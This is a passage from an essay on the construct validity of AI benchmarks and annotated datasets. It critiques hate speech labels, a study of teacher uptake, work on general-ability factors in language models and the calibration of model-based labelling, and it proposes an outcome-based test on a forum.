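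Some of the apparent errors are disagreements about the definition of hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues count attacks on political groups, such as a German tweet calling the Greens vermin, as hate. These attacks make up as much as 66% of the hate in the German sample. Vidgen and colleagues' definition excludes them, so a model that didn't flag them would be correct under that definition but wrong under Tonneau and colleagues'.

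The models in this study are now old, and the two general-purpose ones had only 8 billion parameters, so current models would probably do better. But GPT-6 Sol's near-perfect score on HateCheck does not show how often it would classify random tweets correctly, because HateCheck contains so few of the harmless posts that make up most of Twitter.

A random sample solves only the problem of unrepresentative posts. The labels still come from annotators reading tweets under one team's guidelines, so if those annotators misjudged a dialect, the sample's labels would contain the same error. Detecting that error requires evidence that does not depend on annotators.

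### Teachers' replies and classroom outcomes

*Measuring Conversational Uptake* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of such evidence from education research. It studies uptake, educators' term for how far teachers build on what students say, for example by repeating a student's point or asking a question about it. Thirteen people with experience of teaching mathematics and observing lessons rated uptake as low, middling or high in 2,246 exchanges from American primary school mathematics lessons, with three raters for each exchange. One person's ratings correlated with the average of the other two at 0.474, so the raters agreed only moderately despite their training.

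The researchers then compared several automatic measures with these ratings. The simplest counts how many of the student's words the teacher repeats. The main one uses a language model to estimate how easily someone could tell the teacher's real reply from a random reply by another teacher. "Great try!" could follow almost any remark, so it scores low, while "Why did we take away 10?" fits only a few and scores high. This reply-matching score correlated with the expert ratings at 0.540, only slightly higher than word repetition at 0.523.

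Demszky and colleagues went beyond benchmark results by comparing both measures with outcomes in three kinds of teaching. Each figure in the table shows how many standard deviations the outcome rises when the measure rises by one standard deviation, after allowing for the number of exchanges in the conversation.

| Setting | Outcome | Reply matching | Word repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,600 mathematics lessons | Observers' rating of how the teacher used students' contributions | 0.101 | 0.113 |
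| The same lessons | Observers' rating of the overall quality of teaching | 0.091 | 0.121 |
| 338 simulated lessons | Researchers' rating of the teacher's feedback | 0.127 | 0.123 |
| 4,604 online tutoring sessions | Students' satisfaction | 0.069 | 0.008 (not significant) |
| The same sessions | Manager's rating of the tutor | 0.063 | 0.021 (not significant) |

Reply matching was significantly but weakly related to every outcome. A coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the outcome. In the two classroom settings, counting repeated words worked about as well, so those results don't show that the language model captured anything more than repetition. The two measures performed differently only in the tutoring sessions. Demszky and colleagues suggest that repeating a student's words helps when a whole class is listening but is less useful in a written chat between two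 people.

In the simulated lessons, unlike the real ones, an actor played the students from the same script each time, so teachers could not score higher just because their students said more interesting things. Even so, a teacher who is good at uptake may also be good at many other things that raise the ratings. Demszky and colleagues note that coefficients of this size would be average for an effective educational intervention, but the comparison is generous because they did not change anyone's teaching.

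### Does the study earn the audit's credit?

Li and colleagues gave this study the only Yes grades for convergent and predictive validity in their audit. A Yes for convergent validity requires a significant association with an independent, trusted measure of the same construct. The closest to such a measure here is the observers' rating of how teachers used students' contributions, which is part of an established instrument for assessing mathematics lessons. But that rating covers more than uptake, and its relation to the reply-matching score is very weak. Noise can't explain the weakness, because reducing a true correlation of 0.8 to about 0.1 would take reliabilities so low that their product was under 0.02.

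With 1,600 lessons, even a small effect can easily be statistically significant, and Li and colleagues themselves describe effects of about 0.10 as small. A grade of Partial would be fairer, and the audit would then have no Yes for convergent validity.

The Yes for predictive validity is better supported. Students' satisfaction with their tutoring is a real outcome that no annotator produced, and the reply-matching score predicts it while word repetition does not. However, the score explains only about half a percent of the variation in satisfaction. Most of the other outcomes are ratings by people who judged the same conversations, which makes them closer to evidence of convergent validity. None of the outcomes measures whether students learned.

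All these tests used the automatic scores. Demszky and colleagues did not compare the experts' labels with any outcome, so the evidence supports the labelled dataset only indirectly, through the labels' correlation of 0.540 with the automatic scores. Even for the best-supported paper in the audit, then, it is unknown how well the labels predict anything outside the dataset.

### Claims about general ability

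AI researchers have long drawn conclusions from benchmark results that go beyond what the benchmarks measured. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares ImageNet and GLUE to a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, from the children's book that inspired the paper's title. ImageNet is a large set of labelled pictures that researchers treated as a test of visual understanding, and GLUE is a set of tasks that its creators presented as a test of general language understanding.

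Researchers originally used shared benchmarks for narrow practical tasks such as speech recognition, where they could ask whether the test resembled the work people wanted a machine to do. Raji and colleagues argue that nobody can ask this about "language understanding" in general, and that teams filled such benchmarks with convenient tasks instead of choosing tasks based on a theory of the ability. They also cite Kiri Wagstaff's earlier complaint that machine learning researchers had spent years classifying irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

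Raji and colleagues rightly criticize choosing tasks for convenience, and their criticism applies equally to hate speech datasets collected by keyword. But they ran no experiment, and their conclusion that no dataset can measure a general ability is too strong. Every exam samples a small part of a subject, yet examiners can draw reasonable conclusions if they choose the questions systematically and check the results against later performance.

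*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, by the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, proposes a more systematic way to choose tasks, in which researchers would work out the network of expected relations before building tests. Freiesleben prefers this to a rival account by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, which says a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the differences in scores. Researchers can trace some narrow behaviours of language models to internal components, but not yet anything as broad as reasoning, so Borsboom's requirement would be very hard to meet.

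Borsboom objects that a network of relations is rarely rich enough to single out one psychological concept. Freiesleben replies that psychologists cannot give the same people hundreds of tests, whereas researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same model. More benchmarks would produce more correlations, but if every measure in the network is a benchmark, they could all share a fault, such as a multiple-choice format that rewards good guessing. Freiesleben's paper is a conceptual argument and tests no network on real models.

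For the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns collected the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64, but larger models tend to do better at everything. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore correlate partly because both depend on model size.

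Kearns's model separates the two influences in two steps:

capability = weight × log(model size) + deviation

adjusted task score = loadings × capabilities + measurement error

The deviation is how far a model scores above or below what its size would predict, and a loading is how strongly a task depends on a capability. The adjustment allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions and for scores levelling off near 100%. Earlier methods left out either size or measurement error. When Kearns applied one of them to these scores, a single factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variation, compared with 41% for the largest factor in the new model.

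The results do not quite support Kearns's conclusion that the single "general ability" found in earlier studies was mostly a stand-in for size. The largest factor also explained only 41% when Kearns adjusted the scores but left size out, so the adjustment had already broken up the dominant factor. Adding size did improve the balance between fit and simplicity.

Kearns left out each task in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the best language models' scores on the missing task. The new model had a lower average error than the main alternative, 1.156 against 1.473, and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference in error was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one task. A fair coin would land heads in 12 or more of 19 tosses about 18% of the time. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that some benchmark results predict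 others, since the missing task was always another set of multiple-choice questions.

### Right labels for the wrong reasons

Pita warns that a language model that labels texts for researchers can match trained annotators' labels by relying on a shortcut instead of the construct's definition.

An overall agreement figure can also hide errors that depend on who is speaking. Pita cites a study by Ashwin and others in which four language models labelled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of the 19 labels, the models' errors varied with characteristics of the people interviewed, such as whether they were refugees. For a conventional classifier trained on the human labels, this was true of only one label. For educational ambition, the language models' errors were large enough to reverse a real difference between groups.

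Pita's remedy, grain calibration, splits a construct into yes-or-no questions taken from its theory. The model answers each question separately and quotes the words that support its answer, and a published formula combines the answers into a label. Researchers then check whether the formula gives weight to the questions that matter in the theory. Girón and colleagues' hate speech checklist works similarly, and a check of this kind showed that its decision trees made little use of the question about protected groups.

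Pita leaves testing of the method to a later paper, but its own examples point to a weakness. Researchers fit the formula's weights to human labels, so if people mistake negation for rejection, the weights may reproduce that mistake. A quotation that supports an answer also doesn't prove that the model relied on it. The method could reveal that a model ignores part of a definition, but researchers would still need outside evidence to show that the final labels are right.

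### Testing whether benchmarks predict outcomes

Researchers could measure directly how much benchmark results reveal about hate speech detection. They would need a forum that agreed to share a random sample of posts and records of which posts users reported and who stopped taking part in each discussion. They could then have fixed versions of about 50 models, with known scores on the main hate speech datasets, rate the posts. Each model's score outside the benchmarks would be how much its ratings improve predictions of reports and departures beyond what slurs, rudeness, topic and length already predict.

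If the models that lead on the benchmarks also have the best outside scores, teams could use benchmarks instead of collecting outside scores on similar forums. Researchers would have to rule out the effect that Kearns found, since larger models may lead on both because they are better at everything. They could use an arithmetic benchmark as a control. If it predicted the models' outside scores as well as the hate speech benchmarks did, the hate speech benchmarks would add nothing to the prediction.

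Researchers could use the same forum to test the labels. Annotators would label the posts under each dataset's codebook, and the researchers would state their prediction in advance: hateful posts should mainly drive away members of the group they target, while rude posts should drive people away regardless of group. To test whether the posts cause people to leave, moderators could withhold a random half of the hateful posts and a random half of equally rude posts that the annotators had labelled harmless.

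Suppose that seeing the hateful posts makes an extra 6% of the targeted group leave but only an extra 2% of everyone else, while seeing the rude posts makes an extra 2% of both groups leave. The labels would then have identified something that harms the targeted group in particular. If the hateful posts also made an extra 2% of both groups leave, the labels would have added nothing to a measure of rudeness, however well models predicted them.
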